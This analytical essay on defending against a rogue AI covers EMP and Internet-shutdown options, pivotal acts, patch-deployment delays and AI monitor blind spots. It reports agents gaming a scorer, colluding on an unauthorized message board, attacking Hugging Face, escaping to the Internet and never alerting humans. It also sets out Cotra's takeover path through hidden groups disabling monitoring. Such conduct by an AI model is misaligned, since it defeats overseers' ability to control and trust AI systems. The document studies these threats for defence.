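An electromagnetic pulse would do the most damage. The United States would explode nuclear warheads in space, and the pulse from each would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The rogue AI might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's strength about tenfold, and data centers may be among the better protected buildings. Power lines are more exposed, so the pulse might do more harm to people's electricity supply than to the AI's processors. Other nuclear powers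 could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

Whether such an attack could be right depends heavily on how sure officials are of the threat and how well the pulses work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rogue will otherwise kill all eight billion people, and that the pulses would kill 100 million by cutting off power, water and medicine. If the pulses have a 10% chance of stopping a real threat, expected deaths are 800 million without them and 811 million with them. If that chance is 20%, expected deaths with the pulses fall to 732 million. A modest error about how well walls block a pulse could therefore reverse the decision. People who also count future generations would accept worse odds, while those who think it wrong to kill bystanders would refuse even if the odds were much better.

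Shutting down the Internet would kill fewer people directly, but hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. One way would be to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Its top level depends on 12 operators, nine in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A rogue AI could store the numerical addresses and keep using the Internet after most people had lost access. Cutting physical connections would be slower still, since there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic. These methods would only contain the rogue AI, and people would still have to find and delete it without the Internet to help them coordinate.

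Vermeer thought specialized AI tools relatively more likely to work, though he called them highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue. Both would have to break into innocent people's machines, and either might get out of control. He suspected that a hunter under firm human control might be too constrained to beat an unconstrained rogue. But the hunter could have whole data centers to itself while the rogue scavenged for computing power, which might make up for the constraints.

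These options are weak, but Vermeer deliberately left out local ones, such as cutting power to a data center. He thought those would probably be better than a pulse where possible. Preparing with other countries would also make more measures possible, because no government would have to act alone. The ethical problem is therefore worst for defenders who wait until the rogue AI has spread everywhere.

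### Pivotal acts

A more ambitious plan is to stop rogue AIs from appearing at all. This is tempting because even very good defenders may eventually fail if there are enough takeover attempts. The plan relies on a pivotal act, a single drastic action that would prevent anyone from later building or releasing a world-ending AI. In a common example, an aligned AI makes microscopic robots that melt the processors other AIs would need.

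*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that this may be necessary but very hard. If AI improves gradually, the first aligned systems won't be able to make such robots. They would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then watch everyone closely to prevent new ones, which could fail or lead to nuclear war. The people in charge might not dare to try. If they didn't, more and more people would control AIs able to improve themselves, until someone ordered an AI to hide, build up its strength and attack first.

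A reader pointed out a tension in this argument. If whoever attacks first wins, a pivotal act should also be fairly easy, since it amounts to attacking first. If a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker can't stop everyone else either. The reply was that the act might be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off and the most ruthless person would move first. That puts ethical defenders at a disadvantage, but it matters only if attacking first is decisive. An AI that hides with little hardware may grow slowly, and defenders who can survive its first attack don't lose everything by hesitating.

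Defenders who were free to do anything would themselves be a takeover risk. An AI that could sabotage every rival project and monitor every computer in the world would already have most of the power a rogue AI would seek. If people couldn't later take that power back, the AI would have taken over, whatever its operators had intended. A hidden flaw in its goals could then be fatal, because nobody would be left to oppose it. Having several such AIs wouldn't necessarily be safer. If ten governments each had one, and each AI had an independent 2% chance of a dangerous hidden flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 18%. The other AIs might be able to contain a flawed one, whether they belonged to governments or to separate laboratories like those Bengio has proposed.

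A plan for a pivotal act would also alarm other countries. A government that expected to live under a rival's all-powerful AI would have a strong reason to attack before that AI was ready. Promises that the AI would only prevent disasters might not help, because outsiders couldn't easily verify them. Some people would conclude that talk of the danger was an excuse for seizing power, which would make them less willing to support ordinary defenses.

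### Lawful advantages and emergency powers

The law also gives the defenders advantages. They can buy computers, hire thousands of people and ask for help in public, while a rogue has to steal most of what it needs or trick people into providing it. A phone call to a cloud company may achieve what would take the rogue days of hacking. Banks can freeze the rogue's money, and police can arrest people who knowingly work for it. People are more likely to follow instructions from a health service or an electricity company they trust than from a stranger who threatens them. These advantages grow with time, so they matter more if the defenders survive the first days of a blitz.

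Where the law is too slow, legislators can grant emergency powers in advance. The US Communications Act, for example, already lets the President close or take control of wire communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. It isn't clear whether an attack by an AI that no country controls would qualify, and lawyers shouldn't have to settle that during the attack.

A law for this purpose could say which evidence is enough to act on, which officials may give the order, and what their AIs may do. For instance, it could let the police isolate a computer for 48 hours without the owner's consent and require a judge's approval to keep it isolated longer. Isolating a machine does less harm than wiping it, and the owner can get it back if the alarm was false. The law could also compensate owners, who would have less reason to resist. Governments could agree to honor each other's requests,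 which would leave a rogue with fewer places to hide.

Any emergency powers given to defenders would have to end when the emergency did, but governments are often slow to give such powers up. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year since. An emergency over rogue AI might be harder to end, because nobody could prove that the last copy was gone. Legislators could require a new vote every few weeks to extend the powers, and give control of the defensive AIs' off switch to people who don't command those AIs.

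## Would the defenses be in place in time?

A rogue AI has to beat only the defenses its targets have in place when it attacks, and these are usually much worse than the best ones anyone has invented. Legislators can pass an emergency law in days, but fitting a country's buildings with air filters takes longer.

Deployment delay is the time between when a defense becomes technically possible and when it is in use where people need it. If defenders learn of a danger *W* months before a rogue AI can exploit it, and the defense takes *D* months to deploy, they will be ready only if *D* is less than *W*. Defenders can improve their chances by getting earlier warning or by deploying faster.

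### What people would have to build beforehand

Vitalik Buterin's wish to armor the sheep is part of d/acc, a program he proposed in 2023. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, spells the name out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration." He wants people to speed up technology, but to favor inventions that help defense more than attack and don't concentrate power. These inventions should keep people safe whether or not good people or good AIs are in charge, so the program would still help if aligned AIs turned out to be scarce or weak.

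Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists identify the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, though this helps only those who already own one. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. That is enough to end the outbreak in two months because filters in buildings have already slowed the disease.

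The objection Buterin finds most compelling comes from AI safety researchers, who say that half a century would be enough time to build these defenses, but that AI as capable as people might be three years away, and superintelligence three years after that. His first answer is to make equipment owners legally liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners everywhere a reason to improve their security. He admits that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely to cause an AI disaster.

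If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorization every week. Manufacturers would have to build this lock into the chips long before anyone needed it. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, locked chips would make up 90% of the stock after about 3.3 years, more than half of the six years in the objection. It would happen somewhat sooner if owners scrapped old chips. The signatures would also authorize either all locked chips or none, so a pause would stop the aligned AIs in data centers while a rogue on stolen home computers kept running.

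Yoshua Bengio's plan depends more on good AIs. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) calls for a network of laboratories in several democracies that would develop safe AIs to defend humanity against rogue ones. The laboratories would be nonprofit and independent of any single government, though governments would provide most of the money. An umbrella organization would coordinate them and set safety standards, and their rules would forbid using the AI for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share their progress with each other, so that a rogue AI produced by one of them would face several good AIs at least as capable as itself.

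This plan directly addresses the fear that a rogue AI might be six months ahead of everyone else, but it requires a lot of preparation. The laboratories would need enough computers and researchers to match the leading companies, plus agreements that let them deploy defenses across borders. They would also need a way to align their own AIs, and Bengio accepts that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. He founded a nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, in 2025, but the plan requires an international network of laboratories.

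Bengio wants the laboratories to keep their methods secret, because a rogue AI with Internet access could study published defenses and design attacks to get around them. Buterin prefers openness, and thinks closed-source norms in biotechnology do harm by letting the field resist public scrutiny. Who is right probably depends on the defense. An air filter works just as well after its design is public, but a monitor may not. Secrecy also makes deployment slower, since a hospital can't install a defense it doesn't know about.

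Holden Karnofsky puts more weight on the leading companies. He compares AI development to a race through a minefield, in which a single mine can kill all the runners. A developer may create a rogue AI itself by moving too fast, or let a careless rival create one by moving too slowly. He hopes that cautious developers will stay near the front, make their AIs safe, and then quickly use them to protect everyone. These AIs could fix security holes, watch for dangerous projects and help with alignment research. They could also compete with a rogue AI for money and allies, leaving it fewer easy ways to gain power.

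Companies would have to prepare for this before they had such AIs. Karnofsky wants them to practice deciding which discoveries to publish, protect their models against theft by governments, and set up management that can put safety ahead of profit. Governments would need tests for dangerous AI and ways to stop a project that failed them. Karnofsky expects commercial pressure to produce little of this by itself. Even if making an AI safe took only 10% more effort, he would be nervous, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

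### How much warning a lead provides

There may be enough time, because the biggest spenders on AI training will probably discover each dangerous ability first and can use their stronger models to build defenses before the ability spreads. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the cost of training AI to any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more people reach a given level, but it also lets the biggest spenders reach a higher one.

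A simple calculation gives the length of the delay. If the cost of a given ability halves every *h* months, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget will reach that ability

*h* × log₂(*k*) months

after the leader. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, while hardware prices for the same performance halved about every two years. Together, these would halve the cost every 6.5 months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be 22 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be more than three and a half years behind.

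Few attackers will have to wait that long, because they can download an open model instead of training their own. The best open models trail the leaders by about four months. Once someone releases a model with a dangerous ability, even an attacker with a tiny budget can use that model.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this gap an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that trying to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading would require increasingly invasive controls and still fail, so she would use the gap to prepare. Governments could teach power and water companies about coming attacks, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from a major cyberattack. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting which abilities will appear next.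 Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a similar case for reducing the harm from an ability once it has spread, since its spread gets harder to control as more developers appear.

Defenders can use only part of the buffer, because a cautious developer first has to make its own model safe enough to help. Daniel Kokotajlo expects alignment to delay a company by more than three months. With a four-month lead, that would leave less than a month for finding flaws, writing fixes and getting people to install them. Defenders could start earlier with weaker models they already trust, but those might miss some of the flaws the new model can find.

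### When the rogue is a leading model

Toner says her argument covers people misusing AI, not AI takeover. The buffer exists because a responsible developer has an ability before the attacker does, but if the leading model is itself the rogue, the attacker has it first. Its developer might learn of the danger from a test, or only from the attack.

The developer may also ask the rogue to help with the defense. A company that has trained a model that is very good at hacking will naturally use it to look for security holes. A rogue could report most of the holes it finds, keep a few to itself and write fixes that introduce new ones. Weaker models and human programmers could check its reports and fixes, but these wouldn't include the holes it kept to itself.

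Pilz and colleagues partly recognize this limit. They warn that future models might have abilities that strongly favor attack, or might be impossible to control, and want governments to prepare ways of restricting such models early. Bengio's network would shorten the rogue's lead by ensuring that other laboratories had equally capable AIs, though those laboratories would still have to deploy their defenses.

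Toner's advice about forecasting is still useful, because defenders can often predict roughly what a future model will be able to do, even though they can't use it yet. The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of hacking ability, for example, gave anyone who followed them a reason to expect much better AI hackers within a year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported in August 2026 that preliminary evidence suggested the company's upcoming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. The first customers received Astra early in September. A few weeks is enough time to warn people and restrict access, but not to replace old software in power stations.

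The buffer argument therefore applies well to a criminal using a four-month-old open model, and fairly well to a rogue AI from a laboratory behind the leaders. Against a rogue AI at the frontier, defenders have to rely mainly on precautions they took before they knew exactly what it could do.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of how defenders use a head start. Anthropic (2026) announced it on April 7 with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and six other organizations. The partners could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software before models with similar capabilities became common.

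Finding the flaws went very well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code companies around the world use in their products. Fixes for these projects came much more slowly. In May, Openwall (2026), a security website, recorded the counts of reported and patched flaws from Anthropic's public dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

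| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remained, even if nobody reported another.

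Maintainers have fixed few of the flaws that Anthropic reported, and lack of time no longer explains why. It was a reasonable explanation when Anthropic gave it in May, because most reports were recent and software developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws in more than five months.

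Patching is limited mainly by the people who have to confirm that each flaw is real, report it, design a fix and check that the fix doesn't break anything. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies working on their own code had paid staff and didn't need to persuade a stranger to accept the fix, and they moved much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

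Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, questioned the figures, finding something "fishy" in the data and criticizing Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, the partners had a smaller head start than Anthropic implied, because attackers could already find similar flaws with other models.

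Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's list of individual flaws around the beginning of September and found 202 fixed, while the dashboard listed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his numbers come from Anthropic's own records. If Claude overstates severity that much, the unpatched flaws are less dangerous than their number suggests. Reviewing exaggerated reports also takes time that maintainers could spend on the serious ones.

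About 33,000 possible flaws remain unreported. Many may be trivial or false, but a rogue AI could search the same public code without having to report anything or wait for a volunteer. Garrity found 18 cases in which developers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it, which suggests that others, including a rogue AI, could find the same flaws independently.

If the four-month lag of open models applied to hacking, they would have matched Mythos Preview by early August. A month later, only 421 of roughly 26,000 possible flaws had been patched, even by the more generous count.

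### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects a system only after it is installed, which can take several steps. For example, developers of Brotli, a widely used data compression program, fixed a flaw in their source code in February 2026, but they didn't know it was a security flaw and didn't release a new version then. OpenAI's agents later discovered that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers have since released updated versions. Developers of popular web software that includes Brotli, such as Node.js, have to adopt the new version, and website owners then have to install the updated web software.

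Past attacks show what can happen when a fix is available but not yet installed. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows on March 14, 2017. Fifty-nine days later, on May 12, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments. The same spring, attackers got into the credit agency Equifax through a flaw whose fix had been available for about two months, and stole data on about 147 million people.

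Attackers can be much faster than that. When the Log4j flaw became public in December 2021, attackers began exploiting it on a large scale within about a day. Publishing a patch can help them, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. AI makes that comparison quicker and cheaper.

Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days. A rogue AI that attacks a week after the patch is released will find about 85% of the computers still vulnerable, while one that waits four months will find about 6%. If owners installed patches ten times as fast, about 20% would still be vulnerable after a week. Faster installation would help against a rogue AI that learned of the flaw from the patch, but not against one that had found it before the patch was released.

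Surveys of businesses suggest that new AI defenses could spread slowly too. The US Census Bureau found that 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that pace, half of them would be using it in early 2031. This is only a rough guide, because a firm can count as using AI even if it only uses it to write advertisements, and a firm that doesn't use AI may still be protected by it. For example, if Apple or Google uses AI to fix a phone's software, the owner usually only has to accept an automatic update.

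Central control of updates makes the biggest difference. A cloud company can protect thousands of customers at once, but the owner of a water plant may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown to update its pumps. A rogue AI would look for the plants that hadn't yet updated. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings and requiring more than a password to log in. Defenders could take these familiar precautions now.

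### Who gets the tools first

Early-access programs try to give defenders strong AI before attackers have it. Glasswing added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programs for trusted defenders, and Anthropic will also give other qualifying customers the tools its partners developed. Anthropic is also working with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers deal with bug reports, which addresses the bottleneck more directly than another bug-finding model would.

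The programs favor organizations whose software many others use. That is a sensible way to save time, since one fix by Microsoft can protect far more people than a thousand fixes by small firms. But it leaves out systems that only their owners maintain, such as a city's own billing software or a factory's custom controls. These owners have to find and fix the flaws themselves, often without a security team.

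The platform that Nvidia announced in September for quarantining AI agents could shorten deployment delays, because companies could install a shared design instead of each inventing one. But the claim that it can contain rogue agents comes from Nvidia, which is selling it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was trying to calm fears about AI at the time and told CNBC that "we all need to hope that it's an engineering problem." Nvidia also sells the chips that run AI, and one industry analyst told Bomey and Sabin that security agents working alongside ordinary ones would create new demand for computing. The platform may still work, but buyers need independent tests with agents that are trying to escape it.

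Companies would also have to install the defenses. Bomey and Sabin report that some security teams already feel overwhelmed by new threats and by the choice of products. Another tool may not protect their companies any sooner if nobody has time to set it up.

### What a pause costs the defenders

A developer that stops work on a dangerous model may prevent a rogue AI, but may also deprive defenders of the strongest AI they could have used. OpenAI faced this choice in September 2026, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited Internet access. The company paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

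OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to a statement it made later that month, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, some of which let them reach the Internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses, and the exercise also uncovered the danger in Brotli. The company therefore did useful defensive work with AI while its main training was paused.

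Eleven days is a short delay, but it is more than a fifth of the seven weeks that a model typically stays at the top of the public rankings. The pause gave OpenAI time to repair its controls, which helps if the next rogue AI would have come from OpenAI. But if a rogue was already developing in another company's data center, one of its strongest potential opponents was paused for those 11 days.

Shelving the release probably hurt defenders less than it might seem. For now, they need people to check and fix flaws much more than they need AI to find them. A better bug-finder would mostly lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws, although a model that could also write and test reliable patches would shorten it. GPT-6.1's reported fault also matters more in security work than in most jobs, because a hospital that gives an AI access to its whole network, for example, needs it to stay within its limits.

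A developer doesn't always decide whether its model stays available. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reported that a US directive had forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model worldwide.

If all the leading developers paused together, defenders could keep installing patches, filters and monitors while the most dangerous models stayed as they were. But the pause would have to be long, or deployment much faster than it is now. Since May, open-source maintainers have fixed an average of about 36 of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them every 11 days. At that pace, they would fix roughly 1,200 to 2,400 in one to two years, the length of Buterin's emergency pause. That is between a quarter and just over half of the reported flaws that were still unfixed in November.

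## Would the other AIs act against the rogue?

Faster patches and better laws won't help much if the AIs that are supposed to oppose the rogue don't. They might share the fault that made it go rogue, or serve their own operators faithfully and treat the rogue as somebody else's problem. The rogue might also persuade them not to oppose it.

### Systems built alike

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AIs would probably be either all aligned or all misaligned. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies instead of training a new one for each job. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to rent that AI than to build one. The few that do build one, such as governments that don't trust a foreign supplier, will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers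 will then use their first advanced AIs to help build the next ones, which may inherit the first ones' alignment or misalignment.

If Hubinger is right, a contest between one rogue AI and an aligned majority will probably never happen. Either nearly all strong AIs will be safe and rogues will be rare, or nearly all will be unsafe and people will have no strong AI to turn to.

One reader objected that developers may share algorithms but still adapt their models to different tasks with different data, and that this affects alignment. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, adapting it mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying goals unchanged.

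*Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues, supports part of his argument. They made one model fond of owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, the general-purpose systems that developers start from. So a company that trains new models on the output of old ones could pass on a fault that nobody can see in the data, while a competitor's models would be less likely to pick it up.

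The industry is more varied than Hubinger expected, since several companies train their own leading models. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic and Meta admitted to break-ins during tests soon after OpenAI did, and METR notes that other companies' agents have also reportedly set up unauthorized message boards.

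### Five monitors with one blind spot

Suppose five AI monitors watch for attacks and each misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 attack in 100,000 will get past all five (0.1⁵). But if each attack has a 5% chance of falling in a blind spot they all share, at least 5% of attacks will get past all five, which is at least 5,000 times as many. The table assumes that each monitor still misses 10% overall.

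| Number of monitors | Attacks that all of them miss, if independent | Attacks that all of them miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5% |

With the blind spot, a second monitor nearly halves the number of missed attacks, but the third, fourth and fifth add almost nothing. The defenders would gain far more by replacing one of the five with a monitor that doesn't share the blind spot. If the new monitor also misses 10% of attacks, but independently of the others, the group will miss about 0.5%. Even if it missed half of all attacks, the group would miss only 2.5%, less than with any number of extra copies. Defenders may therefore want to keep some weaker AIs from other developers as monitors, even when a single company sells the best one.

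The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to rely on a monitor that was hardly independent. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had carried out the attack. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent had hidden a malicious change to Hugging Face's code behind a harmless description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

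A monitor can also notice an attack and choose not to report it. The calculation is the same if the 5% represents cases in which all five AIs would rather protect the rogue than report it.

### Whether AIs would take each other's side

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that 20 superintelligent AIs with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Each could work out how the others think and so predict which of them would keep a bargain. People can't read a superintelligent AI's reasoning that well, so they couldn't take part in the deal. In a later exchange with Eric Drexler, he added that it was hubris to think people could make 20 much smarter entities betray each other when all 20 would do better by cooperating.

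*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* prompted a comparison with a poor country whose leader tries to play two rival industrial powers against each other. The scheme fails because the powers understand each other better than the leader understands either of them. Siam, now Thailand, is a somewhat encouraging historical case. It stayed independent in the 19th century partly because neither Britain nor France wanted the other to have it, but it had to give up a lot of territory.

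The AIs' cooperation might also break down over how to share what they won. Suppose *N* unaligned AIs plan a takeover that has a chance *q* of succeeding, and agree to divide everything equally if it does. Each can expect a share of *q*/*N*. With 20 AIs and an even chance of success, that is 2.5% of the total, and with 1,000 AIs it is 0.05%. An AI that cares only about the size of its share would do better to warn people if they reliably offered it more than *q*/*N*. A smaller offer is therefore enough to break up a larger conspiracy, and people may need only one informer. But the AI would have to trust people to keep their promise after the danger had passed. It would also have to believe that the other AIs hadn't foreseen its betrayal, and Yudkowsky thinks the plan would fail on this second condition.

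Drexler thinks people can design systems in which colluding isn't worth the risk for the AIs. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his view that colluding gets harder as AIs become more numerous and their knowledge, situations and roles become more varied and opposed. Developers often have practical reasons to build systems this way. A company that wants reliable answers may ask several different AIs for proposals and have others look for mistakes. A single honest critic could then expose a deception. Drexler complained that researchers had neglected such arrangements for years because they assumed, without an explicit argument, that AIs would inevitably collude.

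In their exchange, Yudkowsky and Drexler disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asked what those AIs could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker AIs could first help design and build strong physical defenses, so that a later superintelligence's plans would have little effect. His answer depends on building those defenses quickly, and people have so far been slow even to install software patches.

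Holden Karnofsky takes a middle position in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He suggests training some AIs purely to find and fix security holes, and rewarding them for finding holes that the others missed. Such an AI would have less reason than a general-purpose one to hide a hole, especially if it couldn't predict what its rivals would report. Other AIs could compete in the same way to audit each other's behavior. Karnofsky also thinks this could work well for a while and then fail silently as people built more capable systems. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

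### What the other agents did in July

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which a large number of AI agents could have acted against other agents and didn't. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them, including the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part in the attack.

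Many of them recognized that they were doing something wrong. One reasoned that the hacking was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and decided to continue. METR describes few responses of any other kind, as the table shows.

| Response | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Joined the attack | About 700 |
| Considered the activity malicious and stayed out of it | 1 |
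| Kept using stolen access but held back from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines | 1 |
| Vetoed another agent's plan to email a real person from a hacked account | 1 |
| Considered telling a human | 3 to 6 |
| Told a human | 0 |

The three individual cases are examples, not a full count, because the investigators checked only some of the records for moral objections. A few dozen of the 533 agents also stayed out of the attack, but they may have objected to it, been busy with other work, or reached the end of their runs. The figures for agents telling a human are more reliable because they come from a search of all the records, although an AI did the search.

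A single warning might have been enough to stop the attack. If each of the 1,200 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of warning somebody, independently of the others, the chance of at least one warning was about 70%. None came, so either each agent's chance was lower or the agents weren't deciding independently. The second explanation is very plausible, because about 95% of the attackers were copies of the same research model.

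The agents that thought about reporting gave ordinary excuses for not doing it. One decided that it wasn't its task to report exposed passwords, and another noted that it had no user to tell. Some took their worries to the message board and treated the other agents as the proper authority. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another forbade it, calling it social engineering, and the first obeyed. So the agents did occasionally restrain each other, but they followed their own rules and didn't involve people.

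Most of the attackers don't seem to have joined to help the group. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that only 21 mentioned helping other agents, while 97 wanted information about the scorer. The investigators didn't have time to check the AI's labels closely. In other parts of the project, though, agents did show loyalty to the group. To learn something useful for the rest, they ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, and several crashed as a result.

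Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion harder helps explain why so many agents cooperated.

| Condition that hinders collusion | Was it present in July? |
|---|---|
| Many AIs have to stay silent | Yes, about 1,200 |
| One defector can ruin the plan | Probably, if OpenAI had understood the warning |
| The AIs have different training and goals | No, nearly all were one model trying to beat the same test |
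| The AIs can't communicate freely | OpenAI intended this, but the agents got round it within a day |
| Each AI makes a single decision | No, many ran for days and dealt with each other repeatedly |
| The AIs know little about their situation | No, they shared what they learned |

The agents also solved the problem of not knowing who had written a message, which might have divided them. By July 13, at least one agent had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys that others could check. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

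These results are evidence against expecting AIs to police each other without being told to, but they are weaker evidence about AIs assigned to stop a rogue. Nobody had asked these agents to watch for misconduct or given them an obvious way to report it. Many had the same kind of impossible task, and one OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigation also didn't show that they were seeking power. A model from another developer did analyze the attack when Hugging Face gave it that job.

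Models sometimes report wrongdoing. In May 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 often took bold action in tests where it discovered serious misconduct by its users and had been told to show initiative. It sometimes locked the users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police. The wrongdoers in those tests were human, so the results don't show that a model would report its own copies as readily. But they suggest that instructions and training, which developers can change, contributed a lot to the silence in July.

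### How close this came to a takeover

In a personal assessment, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went much further than the joint report. Six months earlier, researchers knew about cheating in which single agents edited their own tests or looked up answers. Compared with those cases, she wrote, the attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover.

Cotra was thinking of a takeover that begins with a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She expected leading AIs to be capable of such a deployment within six months. The hidden group would disable the monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models as the company trained them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group would gain control of the company and its future models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models, and the group could seize power by force. Cotra conceded that the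 July agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but she thought they easily could have if they had wanted to fool people rather than a scorer.

Some readers doubted Cotra's assessment. One listed ways an AI might take over, such as building its own industry or seizing large numbers of robots, and thought an AI could not use most of them within six months. But Cotra's forecast for that period covers only the first step. Another reader questioned whether "rogue" was the right word for systems that were trying very hard to finish a task and found that hiding and communicating helped. A third blamed OpenAI for leaving the computers connected to the Internet.

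Cotra's figure of 50% reflects her alarm more than the odds, because it isn't a probability and nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. Her argument depends heavily on newer models joining the group. New agents did join readily in July, but they were mostly copies of the same model with the same aim. A more capable model with different training might refuse to join, or report the group. Hubinger's argument and the owl experiment are reasons to worry that it would do neither, particularly if the company had trained it on work by the compromised agents.

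### Experiments with smaller groups

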